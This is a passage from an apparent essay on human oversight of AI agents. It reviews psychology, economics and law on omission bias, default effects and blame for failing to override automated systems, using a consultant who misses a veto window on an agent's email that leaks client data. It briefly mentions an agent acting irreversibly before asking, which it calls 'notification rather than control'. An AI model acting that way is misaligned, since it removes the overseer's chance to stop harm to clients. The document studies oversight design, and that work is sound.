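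Another scenario from Spranca and colleagues supports this explanation by comparing two omissions. A soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it there. In the other, his body is blocking the antenna and he doesn't move. Of 27 participants, 14 rated the blocking as worse and none rated it as better. If he had been somewhere else, the message would still have failed to arrive in the first ending but would have got through in the second. People seem to be more lenient when the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent.

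But the outcome depended on John just as much when he was silent, and he knew that one sentence from him would have changed Ivan's order. Participants also rated John's morality before they answered the causal question, so they may have decided that he was less bad and then described his causal role to match.

Another possible explanation is that harmful acts seem more intentional than omissions. In everyday life, someone who says nothing may be distracted or ignorant, while someone who recommends a dressing at least meant to recommend it. Participants who saw a single ending rated the acts as more intentional than the omissions, and the difference was largest for Ellen. Her lie leaves little doubt that she wanted to harm Peter's case, whereas she could have kept quiet because she disliked dealing with the police.

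Spranca and colleagues tested whether differences in intent explain the bias by rewriting the tennis story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it anyway. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same as in the version where he speaks. Ten of those 33 still judged speaking to be worse, and none judged silence to be worse, so differences in intent can't fully explain the bias. They may explain part of it, because the share of participants who showed the bias was less than half that in the first experiment, but the researchers had also changed other details.

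People may also judge behaviour against what is normal. Doing nothing is usually the norm, and it is easier to imagine John not speaking than to think of everything he might have said. A bad result may therefore seem worse when it follows from an unusual act. *Reference points and omission bias*, by Baron and Ritov, found some support for this in hypothetical decisions. Participants always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did. This difference shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one, which suggests that people give unusual acts extra credit as well as extra blame.

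If actions simply counted for more than omissions, helpful acts should earn as much extra credit as harmful acts earn extra blame. Spranca and colleagues asked participants to rank the behaviour of a mechanic who sees a train rolling towards some workers and can switch it to another track. Of 32 people, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards three men than to leave it heading for three, and nobody thought the opposite. When only two men were at risk in the end, ten people ranked switching above leaving the train alone and nine ranked it below, even though switching had spared a group of three. The explanation from intent also fails to account for this asymmetry, because a clearer intention to help should earn extra credit.

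"Norm" can also mean a rule about what people ought to do, and this version poses the most serious challenge to the whole literature. John breaks a rule against tricking people into harm when he recommends the dressing, but at most a duty to warn a rival when he says nothing. Some participants in the original study said this, and held Ivan responsible for asking what was in the dressing. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that earlier researchers had failed to match the rules that the act and the omission broke. When they used equivalent rules in their own experiments, the effect disappeared, even if the person foresaw and intended the harm.

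Their result suggests that people are not lenient towards inaction in general but excuse it when nobody had clearly required an act, which would fit the familiar stories well. But it is difficult to match the norms for acting and not acting without changing something else. If John were Ivan's doctor, for instance, he would have a strong duty to warn Ivan, but staying silent would also betray a patient's trust. Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a critique of a different set of moral dilemmas, that swapping acts and omissions while keeping the norms equivalent is almost inherently problematic. This disagreement makes it risky to apply the average effect to an overseer whose job is to check an agent's actions, since she has a duty that John lacked.

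Would-be punishers also have a more practical reason to judge omissions less harshly: omissions are harder to prove. If John recommends the dressing, the waiter can repeat his words. If John keeps quiet, an accuser has to show that he remembered the allergy and the recipe. Accusing someone without proof can make enemies, so people may have developed a general caution about condemning omissions, which they apply even when they know from the story what John was thinking.

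The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The money game suggests that people expect omissions to attract less punishment, but they could expect that for any of the reasons above. Participants also rarely treat ease of detection as morally important. When Spranca and colleagues described someone taking $20 of another customer's change from a shop counter, only four of 27 people rated doing so in view of others as worse than doing so unseen. One participant who read the tennis story pointed out that nobody else would know about John's silence, but still called him equally immoral in both endings. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a habit of caution could influence people who would reject it as a reason.

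### From John's guilt to one's own

Most of these participants judged somebody else, so they were assigning responsibility to others. A person who judges her own omission knows what she intended, which removes one reason for leniency. But she also has more to gain from an excuse, and Spranca and colleagues suggest that people find the distinction between acts and omissions attractive partly because it limits what they have to answer for. These influences have opposite effects, so we can't infer the size of the bias in the person responsible from its size in observers. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that it differs between judgements of oneself and of others, but they had too few studies to be sure.

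Some of the older experiments put participants in the story, and they suggest that people can show omission bias about their own imagined behaviour. In one, a cashier gives "you" $100 too much. You either say nothing when the cashier adds it to your account or pick it up when the cashier puts it on the counter. Twelve of 27 participants rated picking it up as more immoral, and none rated it as less immoral. In a similar story about a friend's car accident, 14 to 16 of the 27, depending on whether there was another witness, thought that lying to the police would be worse than letting them charge the wrong driver.

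The medical experiment comes closer to measuring how responsible people feel. People also preferred inaction when they imagined themselves as the patient, by 14 points, so the preference doesn't depend on the risk falling on someone else. One participant who preferred no treatment admitted that treatment was slightly safer, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". This participant was willing to accept a higher risk to avoid the greater blame they expected to feel, or at least face, after acting.

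Judgements of others and of oneself may also have a common source. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) measured how much people disliked performing harmless actions that resemble violence, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife. In four experiments, this dislike was a better predictor than reactions to a victim's suffering of how strongly people condemned harmful behaviour in moral dilemmas, whether their own or someone else's. Miller and colleagues suggest that people may judge others by imagining how performing the action would feel. If so, an omission gives them little to imagine or to recoil from afterwards. However, tapping "approve" on a phone is hardly more unpleasant than leaving the phone in a pocket, so this may be a weak source of omission bias for software.

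Research on regret mostly shows a similar pattern. In a well-known comparison by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Paul considers selling his shares but keeps them, while George sells his. Each then finds that he should have done the opposite. People tend to expect George to feel worse. Both this study and Baron and Ritov's, which asked participants how they themselves would feel about chance outcomes, measured imagined feelings rather than the feelings of people who had just caused a loss.

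Jamison and colleagues expected the same pattern for John and Ellen but found the opposite. Participants thought both would regret saying nothing slightly more than acting, though they didn't think either regretted much. They may have pictured John wishing he had done more to win, or they may have been reluctant to credit someone they condemned with any remorse. Neither explanation shows how John would feel or how a participant would feel in his place.

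Regret is also an uncertain sign of responsibility. George can regret selling his shares without thinking that he owes anyone an apology. The consultant might feel that she owes the client an apology for a leak she failed to stop, but still think that she was right to be in the meeting.

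## Whether an unused veto counts as an omission

The consultant's missed veto looks a lot like John's silence about the salad dressing, so it is tempting to apply the research on omission bias to it directly. The argument would run as follows:

1. An overseer who lets a veto window expire has omitted to stop the agent's action.
2. People feel less responsible for a harm they allow by omission than for an equal harm they cause by acting.
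3. Therefore, an overseer will feel less responsible for a harm she failed to veto than for one she approved.

Both premises need qualifying. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that an overseer who stays silent knows as much about the action as one who approves it.

### Four kinds of silence

Nobody had stopped the consultant's email by ten past two, but it would be strange to say that everyone in the world had omitted to stop it. The philosopher Randolph Clarke argues that not doing something usually counts as an omission only if some norm called for doing it, unless the person deliberately refrained. The agent addressed its notice to the consultant, whose job included checking such notices, so a norm called for her to look. To have omitted to stop the email, she must also have been able to stop it, and her silence could have come from four different situations.

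| What happened | Could she have stopped the email? | Did she know what it was? | What did she decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She read the notice and let it run | Yes | As far as the notice described it | To let the email go |
| She saw the notice but didn't read it | Yes | No, but she could have found out | Not to read the notice |
| She never saw the notice | Only in the sense that the button worked | No | Nothing |
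| She saw the notice too late | Not by then | Only afterwards | Nothing |

A consultant who reads the notice and puts the phone away has made a decision, but it may not be a decision to leak anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who alerts a burglar by turning on a light. She turns on the light intentionally but doesn't alert the burglar intentionally. Likewise, if the notice mentioned only "project figures", the consultant intentionally let the email be sent but didn't intentionally leak the other clients' data. Silence and approval don't differ on this point, because a consultant who approved an equally vague request wouldn't have leaked the data intentionally either.

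If she saw the notice and carried on with her meeting, she made a decision about the notice, not the email. She is like the man who ignored the sign above the treadmill button, and how much we blame her should depend on how reasonable it was to ignore the notice. Ignoring the only notice of the month is careless, but ignoring the fortieth of the day is easier to excuse if the other 39 were harmless.

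If her phone was in her bag, she could have stopped the email only in the sense that the button worked and she could move her thumb. She had no reason to reach for the phone just then, so she lacked practical control as well as knowledge. Clarke thinks people can be to blame for omissions they don't notice, such as forgetting to bring home the milk they promised to buy, if they fell below a standard of attention they could have met. But unlike the forgetful shopper, who once knew what he had to do, the consultant never knew about this email and at most forgot to check her phone.

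At 2:12, there is nothing left to veto, so not pressing the button isn't an omission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action. The consultant may now have a separate duty to limit the leak by phoning the client.

A lack of control may also excuse silence more than it excuses approval. If a consultant knowingly approves a leak, a bug that would have sent the email anyway does little to excuse her. The case is less clear if she knowingly lets the email go and the veto button turns out to have been broken. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a man who decides not to swim out to a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. It seems right to blame him for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. By the same reasoning,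 the consultant deserves blame for her decision but perhaps not for the leak.

### The feeling of not pressing a key

*Something from nothing* (Weller, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) studied how people feel about their own inaction, using a task structured much like a veto window. A virtual pinball machine showed an arrow pointing left or right and launched a ball that way unless the participant pressed a key in time to send it the other way. The time limit was 1.5 seconds at first and then depended on each person's reaction times. The colour of a signal showed whether participants had to press, had to refrain or could choose.

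After some trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they felt they had caused the ball's movement. When they were free to choose, their ratings averaged 77 after pressing the key and 58 after letting the default run. People can therefore feel that they cause things by deliberately doing nothing, though less strongly than when they act. When they had no choice, the averages were 47 for pressing and 18 for refraining. The 18 did not differ significantly from their rating when the machine launched the ball at random before they could act. A consultant whose employer had told her to leave routine emails alone might likewise feel that a leak had little to do with her.

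Weller and colleagues also asked participants how responsible they felt for their own action or inaction, and found the same pattern. This is some of the best evidence that people feel less responsible for omissions, although it doesn't show how responsible participants felt for where the ball went.

The size of the gap varied a lot. A second experiment used a rotating clock hand, as in the original binding study, and participants heard one tone if they pressed a key and another if they didn't. The ratings for pressing and not pressing were 64 points apart, but participants could predict the tone's timing less well when they did nothing, which may have widened the gap. In two later versions of the pinball game, the gap was 24 and 36 points. Participants in these versions first moved the mouse to the words "keypress" or "no keypress", so even choosing not to press involved a small act, but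 they still felt less like the cause when they did nothing afterwards.

Deliberate inaction also produced some binding. Participants judged a tone to be 23 milliseconds earlier when it followed deliberate inaction than when they couldn't control it. The shift was 73 milliseconds when the tone followed a keypress. In the later pinball games, binding after inaction was significant at only one of the three delays in each version.

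Deliberate silence may be just as intentional as a click, but the philosopher Carolina Sartorio has argued that the two work differently. On her view, when someone deliberately doesn't act, her lack of an intention to act matters causally, rather than her intention to refrain. If so, the consultant who reads the notice and the one who never sees it let the email out in the same causal way, and they differ in what they knew. This might help explain why even a deliberate choice to do nothing feels less like causing something.

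The pinball results may still not apply to a leak, since nobody is harmed when a ball rolls left. Weller and colleagues expect people to feel more agency over inaction when the stakes are moral, and they treat their results as a lower bound. That expectation is a guess, because they also report that experiments comparing good and bad outcomes have had mixed results.

A more serious difficulty is that pressing the key overrode the default, so Weller and colleagues compared using a veto with not using it. The argument depends on how approving an action compares with not vetoing it. Using a veto may itself be unusual, because Pfister (2021) found that people reported a sense of agency for preventing an event but showed no binding.

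### When other people can see the choice

*The Omission Strategy* used a money game with a victim and something close to a veto window. One player, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the time ran out, an automatic transfer gave the taker 85 cents and left the owner with nothing, which was worse for both than the taker choosing 90 cents. The share of takers who let the time run out was 28% when nobody could punish them and 51% when a third party could fine them. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the shares were 21% and 49%.

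The takers were right about the third parties. In the first experiment, third parties fined takers an average of 14 cents for letting the timer run out and 21 cents for choosing to take 90 cents. In a follow-up, where takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing it, the average fine for taking it rose to 30 cents. But the owners, whose money was at stake, rated letting the timer run out and choosing to take the money as about equally wrong. The consultant's clients may likewise be less forgiving of a missed veto than her colleagues are.

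People seem to judge omissions more leniently partly because they doubt that the person caused or intended the harm, as Kordes-de Vaal (1996), in *Intention and the omission bias*, and Cushman and Young (2011) both argue. Clear evidence that someone meant to let a harm happen should therefore reduce this leniency.

DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, tested the effect of this kind of evidence with scenarios about a person in mortal danger. Some perpetrators opted out of a rescue by pressing a button that clearly had no effect on the victim. Participants judged them as harshly as perpetrators who had directly caused the death. The button only left evidence of a choice, so this result is better support than the money game for the idea that people excuse omissions because they are hard to prove.

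A developer could add a similar button, marked "Seen", to a veto notice. Pressing it wouldn't affect whether the email went out. If the consultant pressed it at 2:03 and the data leaked at 2:10, other people might judge her much as if she had approved the email. An automatic log of when the notice appeared on her screen would be weaker evidence, because the notice could have appeared without her reading it.

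But a record doesn't always count against someone. Oda (2022) gave 377 Japanese adults a story about a person who was willing or unwilling to donate organs after death, and who either recorded this on a driving licence or didn't. Participants rated people who recorded a refusal as more moral than people who refused without recording it. On average, participants didn't think refusing was immoral, so they may have given credit for openness. The consultant's "Seen" button would therefore probably hurt her only if people thought she should have stopped the email.

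### An overseer is not a bystander

One reason to think the consultant ought to have stopped the agent is that she started it, which was an act. Philippa Foot distinguished between starting a harmful sequence of events and allowing one already under way to continue. Philosophers often illustrate allowing harm, as Henning (2025) does, with a runaway trolley that will kill one person unless you use a switch to redirect it. You didn't set the trolley moving, whereas the consultant gave the agent its task and then failed to stop it.

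*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of an overseer's responsibility lies in what she does before the agent acts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, too many to review one by one without losing the benefit of having an agent. They argue that she should set rules beforehand, including when the agent must refer a message to her. She is then answerable for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. By this standard, the consultant owes her clients an account of the leak even if she never saw the notice.

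This gives her some responsibility in all four kinds of silence, but it doesn't make a missed veto as bad as an approval. She would also have started an agent that asked for explicit approval, so starting it can't explain a difference between the designs. The objection is stronger if she picked the veto window herself, because she then chose to have emails sent unless she objected, and weaker if her employer configured the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents that ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer, but a company can still give the two jobs to different people.

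Another objection is that an overseer has a duty to intervene. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, ran three experiments that varied the relationship between the actor and the victim, such as whether they were friends or strangers, or whether the actor was the victim's superior or equal. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) cite the results as evidence that people judge the same behaviour differently depending on who does it and which expectations it violates. If so, the consultant's professional duty to her clients should make her silence look worse than a stranger's.

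But the duty of confidentiality should also make her approval look worse, because she breaks it either way. The duty narrows the gap in blame between approval and silence only if it adds more blame to silence. Willemsen and Reuter found that the omission effect vanished when acts and omissions broke equivalent rules, which suggests that it might. If they are right, people should be much less willing to excuse inaction when someone has a duty to check an agent's actions.

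Someone with a duty also needs the means to carry it out. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can override and stop them, and it requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to trained staff with sufficient authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that a person's mere presence is not enough. These rules may not cover an agent that emails spreadsheets, but the consultant faces the same problem. If her firm blamed her for not vetoing an email when she saw the notice only at 2:12, she would be what Fink, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), calls a "liability sponge".

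### What courts make of silence

Contract law usually does not treat silence as acceptance. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew never replied, and the court found no contract, even though he had wanted to sell. An existing relationship can reverse the rule. Under the German Commercial Code, a merchant whose business is managing other people's affairs must promptly answer an offer of such work from an existing client, and silence counts as acceptance. People can also agree in advance that silence will mean yes, which is roughly what the consultant does if she turns on a veto window.

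Criminal courts in English-speaking countries usually punish an omission only if the person had a duty to act. In 1902, an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter after he went to lunch leaving a crossing gate open and a train killed a man on a cart. His job gave him the duty to shut the gate. A person can also acquire a duty by creating a danger. In 1983, the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Weller and colleagues point out that France, Germany and Spain can punish even a bystander for failing to help a person in danger.

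The gatekeeper had accepted a job, like an overseer, and the smoker had started something dangerous, like the user of an agent. These earlier acts made their omissions punishable. But the smoker's duty to deal with the fire began only when he woke and saw it, which would count in favor of the consultant who never saw the notice. The verdicts are also evidence of how others assigned responsibility, not of how guilty the gatekeeper felt.

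### When silence could feel worse than approval

Even if omissions generally trouble people less than acts do, an unused veto need not trouble them less than an approval. Suppose one consultant reads a veto notice that lists both sheets and lets the email go, while another glances at the covering note and taps "approve". Only the first consultant knew about the confidential data, and that knowledge could easily outweigh any comfort she took from having done nothing.

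The average could also mislead, because everyone who approves an email has at least seen a request, whereas leaks under a veto window can come from all four kinds of silence. Suppose people rate their responsibility at 80 out of 100 both for approving a leak and for deliberately letting one happen, but at 30 if they never saw the notice. If people missed the notice in half of the leaks under a veto window and deliberately allowed the rest, the average rating would be 55. A researcher could mistake the 25-point gap for omission bias, even though people rated deliberate silence the same as approval. A fair test would have to compare people who had read the same description of the email, had time to stop it and knew what their silence would do.

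## Default effects: what people do when silence means yes

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Explicit approval works like opt-in, where silence means no, and a veto window works like opt-out, where silence means yes. Researchers have studied both arrangements for decades, mostly in decisions about pensions, insurance and organ donation. They usually count what people choose, so their results are better evidence of how many bad emails an agent would send than of how responsible anyone would feel afterwards. A smaller group of experiments, in which one person's silence costs another person money, is more relevant to responsibility.

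### Why people leave defaults alone

One reason people stay with a default is the effort of changing it. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a scheme that let American employees join their company's retirement savings plan by signing a postcard, with the savings rate and investments already filled in. Simplified enrolment of this kind raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. Reminding people seems to have done much less. A survey about their company's plan went to 1,503 employees who had not joined it. Within four months, 3.3% of those who answered had joined, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. Only 123 people answered, but most of them had probably not stayed out because they forgot.

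People also take defaults as advice. In 2001, Madrian and Shea studied a company that had begun to enrol some employees automatically and put their savings in a default fund. Employees who weren't enrolled automatically moved their own savings towards the same fund. The default saved them no paperwork, so they probably took it as a hint from the company. They didn't copy the default savings rate, perhaps because they knew how much they could afford to save but not how to invest it.

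A default can also become the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. If the consultant thinks of the email as a draft, not sending it leaves things as they were, but if she thinks of it as already on its way, stopping it takes something from the client. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

Gärtner and Sandberg (2017), in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, let people divide money with a stranger. In one experiment, ticking the box beside the selfish division in advance made little difference. In another, participants were told they would receive $1.05 and the stranger 5 cents, then chose whether to confirm this or switch to 70 cents each. About 58% confirmed it, whereas 34% chose the same division when it wasn't presented as already theirs. Both options required a click, so effort can't explain the difference. When the researchers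 repeated the comparison with a shorter time limit, the gap was only ten percentage points and could have been due to chance.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants in total. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If people's inclinations follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share choosing an option from 50% to about 75%, or from 10% to about 27%.

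The effects vary widely around the average. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that the meta-analysis had an *I*² of 98%, which means almost all the variation between its results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Many of the studies found no effect or a negative one, so 0.68 would be an unreliable forecast for any particular veto window.

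Publication bias may also have made the average too high. In 2022, Maier and colleagues reanalysed a larger collection of studies on "nudges", which are changes to how choices are presented, and found no clear evidence of an average effect after correcting for this bias. Defaults were only one kind of nudge in that collection, so we can't tell from this result how far 0.68 should fall, but it is safer to treat it as an overestimate. The savings records are harder to dismiss because they show what employees did with their own pay, and the differences are large.

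### A company that made its employees choose

Besides opt-in and opt-out, an organization can require people to choose. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had done this, though not as an experiment. Until November 1997, every new full-time employee had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the savings plan. The company then replaced the form with a telephone number that employees could call to join.

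Carroll and colleagues compared about 2,200 people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to return a form, with about 2,300 hired in the same months of 1998, who had to call to join the savings plan. After three months, 69% of the first group had joined, compared with 41% of the second. The gap narrowed to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The second group took 30 months to reach the level the first had reached in three. This suggests that many of them wanted to save but hadn't got round to it.

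The company changed other things along with the form. Employees who declined to join had to wait until the following January for another chance, which might have hurried some of them into joining. But this could explain a gap only in the first year, and the gap lasted much longer. The company also moved from paper to telephone, and Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of that change. The other changes made the plan more attractive to the later group, so they probably narrowed the gap.

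Carroll and colleagues take their evidence on opt-out from earlier studies of other companies. Switching from opt-in to automatic enrolment could raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points. About three-quarters of participants at first kept both the savings rate and the investments that the company had picked. Those rates were often 2% or 3% of pay, while employees who chose their own rate saved about 7% on average. Opt-out therefore enrolled the most people but left many of them with defaults that probably didn't suit them.

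For the design of AI agents, it matters that the company treated an unreturned paper form as a refusal, just as it later treated an employee who never called. Silence had the same effect under both systems, yet enrolment differed by 28 percentage points. The company had not publicised what would happen to people who ignored the form, and it put the form in a packet with legally required ones. Staff chased anyone who didn't return it, and only about 5% never did.

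Two versions of explicit approval could differ in the same way. In one, the request waits in a list that the consultant can ignore all day. In the other, it covers her screen until she answers yes or no. The agent does nothing without her consent in either version, but she will answer many more requests in the second, though she may not read them. Carroll and colleagues found no sign that the deadline made people choose their savings rates more haphazardly, but those employees had up to 30 days to think about one decision.

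### When it is worth making people choose

Carroll and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when a required choice is best. Suppose an employee loses an amount *L* in every period that she stays with a default that doesn't suit her. Changing it takes effort, more in some periods than in others, so she waits until the effort is low enough. If *p* is the probability that she acts in any given period, her expected total loss is:

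average effort when she acts + *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The fraction is the number of periods she can expect to wait. If *p* is 0.2, she waits four periods on average and loses 4*L* before she acts. If the company made her choose at once, she would avoid this loss, but she might have to make the effort in a busy week.

A procrastinator gives too much weight to today's effort, so her *p* is lower than she would like, and the small losses add up. A slightly unsuitable default can therefore leave her worse off than a terrible one, which would have made her act immediately.

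In this model, a required choice is best if people procrastinate a lot and differ widely in what suits them. If they want roughly the same thing and don't procrastinate too badly, a default in the middle of the range is better. If they differ widely but procrastinate little, the best default is near one end of the range, where it suits some people and is bad enough for others that they switch quickly. The model also assumes that employees know their own interests better than the company does. Carroll and colleagues doubt this for investments, where they would prefer a well-chosen default.

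Part of this reasoning carries over to agents. If nearly every email the agent proposes is harmless, sending by default suits nearly all of them. If good and bad emails are mixed together and only the consultant can tell them apart, there is more reason to make her choose. But the losses in the model build up slowly and stop when the employee acts, while a leak does most of its damage at once, so the case for asking the consultant first is stronger than in the model.

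### Where savings plans and agents differ

New employees make their choice once, and it can last for years, while an overseer may have to decide dozens of times a day. Under explicit approval, the agent can't proceed until she answers, so when she is tired, clicking yes may be the easiest way to get her work done. The same reluctance to make an effort that kept employees out of the savings plan could then lead her to approve the agent's action, even though silence would block it.

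The consultant also has only ten minutes to object, whereas an employee enrolled automatically can leave the plan next month. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies. Defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and with more time their advantage was trivial or absent. The defaults studied automatically committed people to a desired behaviour, as when a form counts them as organ donors unless they object. If the result also holds for agent actions, a short veto window could make the consultant more likely to let an email go out, even if she sees the notice immediately.

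An agent also chooses which action to ask about. Every new employee got the same question on the company's form, but the consultant gets a request only because the agent has settled on a particular email to a particular client, so she may reasonably take it as a recommendation to say yes. Under a veto window, she can follow that recommendation by doing nothing, which is also the easy option. Under explicit approval, doing nothing may still be easier, but it goes against the recommendation, so the default of not sending is probably weaker than it would be on a form that doesn't imply a recommendation.

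### Games in which silence costs someone else money

Employees who ignore a savings plan mostly hurt themselves, but if the consultant ignores a veto notice, she may hurt her clients. Economists use the dictator game to study choices that affect other people. In this game, one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say.

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) gave choosers two possible divisions. A computer could cut the chooser off at a random moment within ten seconds and pick a division itself, so a selfish result no longer proved that the chooser had been selfish. Gärtner and Sandberg report that 24% of choosers were cut off. Some may have welcomed the excuse, but others may not have decided in time. Across several conditions that blurred the link between choice and result, Dana and colleagues found significantly less generosity than when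 the link was clear. They concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

In another of their conditions, choosers could avoid finding out how their choice would affect the other player. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed that people used this option and became less fair, even under stricter anonymity. Grossman later found that 25% of people chose not to know when they had to choose actively, but 54% remained ignorant when ignorance was the default.

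This result applies to explicit approval as much as to a veto window, because people who must click to approve can still stay uninformed by doing nothing. The consultant has to approve the email, but she won't learn about the second sheet in the attachment unless she looks.

In the money game from *The Omission Strategy*, takers let a 15-second timer run out much more often when a third party could fine them. A follow-up is further evidence that they did this to avoid actively choosing, rather than for the payoff. When takers could get the same division of money only by selecting it, 6% chose it without a third party and 15% with one, a difference that could have been due to chance.

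The takers who let the timer run out may not have been trying to keep more money. After fines, they kept about 71 cents on average, while those who chose to take 90 cents kept about 69. But participants expected the fines to differ less, at 21 cents for silence and 23 for choosing, which would have left a silent taker with 64 cents and one who chose with 67. If the takers shared that view, they either gave up about 3 cents to avoid being condemned or miscalculated in the 15 seconds they had.

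Victims may be lenient as well. Cox, Servátka and Vadovič varied which of two divisions was the status quo in an ultimatum game, where the recipient can punish the other player by rejecting the offer, which leaves both with nothing. According to Gärtner and Sandberg, recipients punished a selfish choice less often when the selfish division was the status quo than when the fair division was. This seems to conflict with the money game, where the owners rated silence and active taking as about equally wrong. But silence left those owners with nothing, while active taking left them 10 cents, so anger at the worse result may have offset their leniency towards silence.

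The recipients in Cox and colleagues' game may also have been responding to the status quo rather than to silence, because keeping the existing division could still require an action. A consultant who clicks "approve" on something the agent has already started might get some of the same leniency.

### When nobody can punish

Gärtner and Sandberg tried to isolate the effect of silence from everything that usually comes with it. In their main comparisons, everyone saw the same selfish division of money as the default, but some had to click to confirm it, while others could accept it by letting a timer run out. In the first experiment, 400 people in a Copenhagen laboratory each made 14 choices. In the first choice, they could keep 90 kroner and give the other player 10, or have both players receive 70. Everyone had to wait for the 40-second timer to finish whether they clicked or not, so silence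 saved no time. The later experiments were online and had about 450 people each. Each person made a single choice, and a third saw no default.

| Experiment | Timer | Chose selfishly when they had to click | Chose selfishly when silence was enough | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first choice | 40 seconds | 43.8% | 46.7% | 3 (−11 to 17) |
| Online, 2014 | 40 seconds | 57.6% | 56.3% | −1 (−13 to 10) |
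| Online, 2016 | 20 seconds | 45.6% | 48.0% | 2 (−9 to 14) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The intervals are wide, but when Gärtner and Sandberg pooled the laboratory choices that had a selfish default, the difference was 0.4 points, with an interval from −6 to 6. In the online experiments, people could accept the selfish division by clicking or by waiting, and only about a tenth of those who took it did so by waiting. Since the total taking it didn't rise, those who waited would probably have clicked if they had been required to.

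Veto windows may still be harmful. Gärtner and Sandberg deliberately removed the extra effort, the shortage of time and the chance of not noticing the choice, all of which a real veto window can have. Their participants also knew exactly what would happen if they did nothing. The result applies most closely to a consultant who has read a complete notice, has time to stop the email and expects nobody to hold it against her if she does. She may be about as likely to let the email go whether or not that requires a click.

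The results of these games are consistent if people use silence mainly to escape blame. Nobody could punish the players in Gärtner and Sandberg's experiments, so they had little to gain by staying silent. In *The Omission Strategy*, silence could reduce a taker's fine. Dana and colleagues' choosers faced no fine, but being cut off let them leave some doubt about who had made the choice. A consultant whose manager reviews every leak might therefore be more tempted to let a doubtful email go out by staying silent than one whose manager never looks, though the manager intends the opposite. This is an inference from games played for small sums, and the consultant's only gain from a leak is the trouble she saves.

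A person may also escape some blame just by using an agent. In an experiment by Coffman, third parties punished people less for taking money through an intermediary than for taking it directly, even though the intermediary had to obey.

This account leaves some results unexplained. In *The Omission Strategy*, 28% of takers let the timer run out even when nobody could punish them, although this left both players worse off. In Gärtner and Sandberg's 2014 experiment, only about 6% of people stayed silent when they were free to do so. Some takers may have run out of time, because they saw the exact amounts only when their 15 seconds began, but nobody has shown that this explains the whole difference between the two experiments.

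Researchers also can't yet say whether third parties excuse silence itself or excuse people for accepting a default, because the silent option in *The Omission Strategy* was also the default. Gärtner and Sandberg suggest separating the two in a game where punishment is possible. That game would measure what people do and how others judge it, but researchers would also have to ask the silent players how responsible they felt.

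## Responsibility when people fail to override a machine

The consultant's position is closer to that of someone supervising a machine than to that of a player in a money game. A driver whose car steers itself can take the wheel, just as the consultant can press the veto button, and in both cases the machine carries on if the person does nothing. Most researchers have studied failures to override a machine by asking people to read about a crash and say who was to blame, which measures ascribed responsibility. Only a few have put participants in the supervisor's role and asked how responsible they felt.

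### Swerving wrongly and failing to swerve

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to monitor the first and correct any mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the basic stories, a pedestrian died who could have been saved.

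In a harmful intervention, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the main driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian and the second driver didn't swerve. If the machine was driving and a person was monitoring, a missed intervention is much like an unused veto, except that the person gets no notice and has to spot the danger unprompted.

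Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings into one score. When the driver was a machine, participants rated either the car or the company that designed it. After a harmful intervention, the driver who swerved scored higher than the driver who had been on a safe course, by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. It made no reliable difference whether the person or the machine had swerved.

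After a missed intervention, both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the person more.

| Study | What participants read | People in the analysis | Points by which the human's rating exceeded the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short stories about an avoidable death | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | The same kind of story | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Dilemmas between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
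| 4 | Realistic newspaper articles about a missed intervention | 375 | 10.7 |
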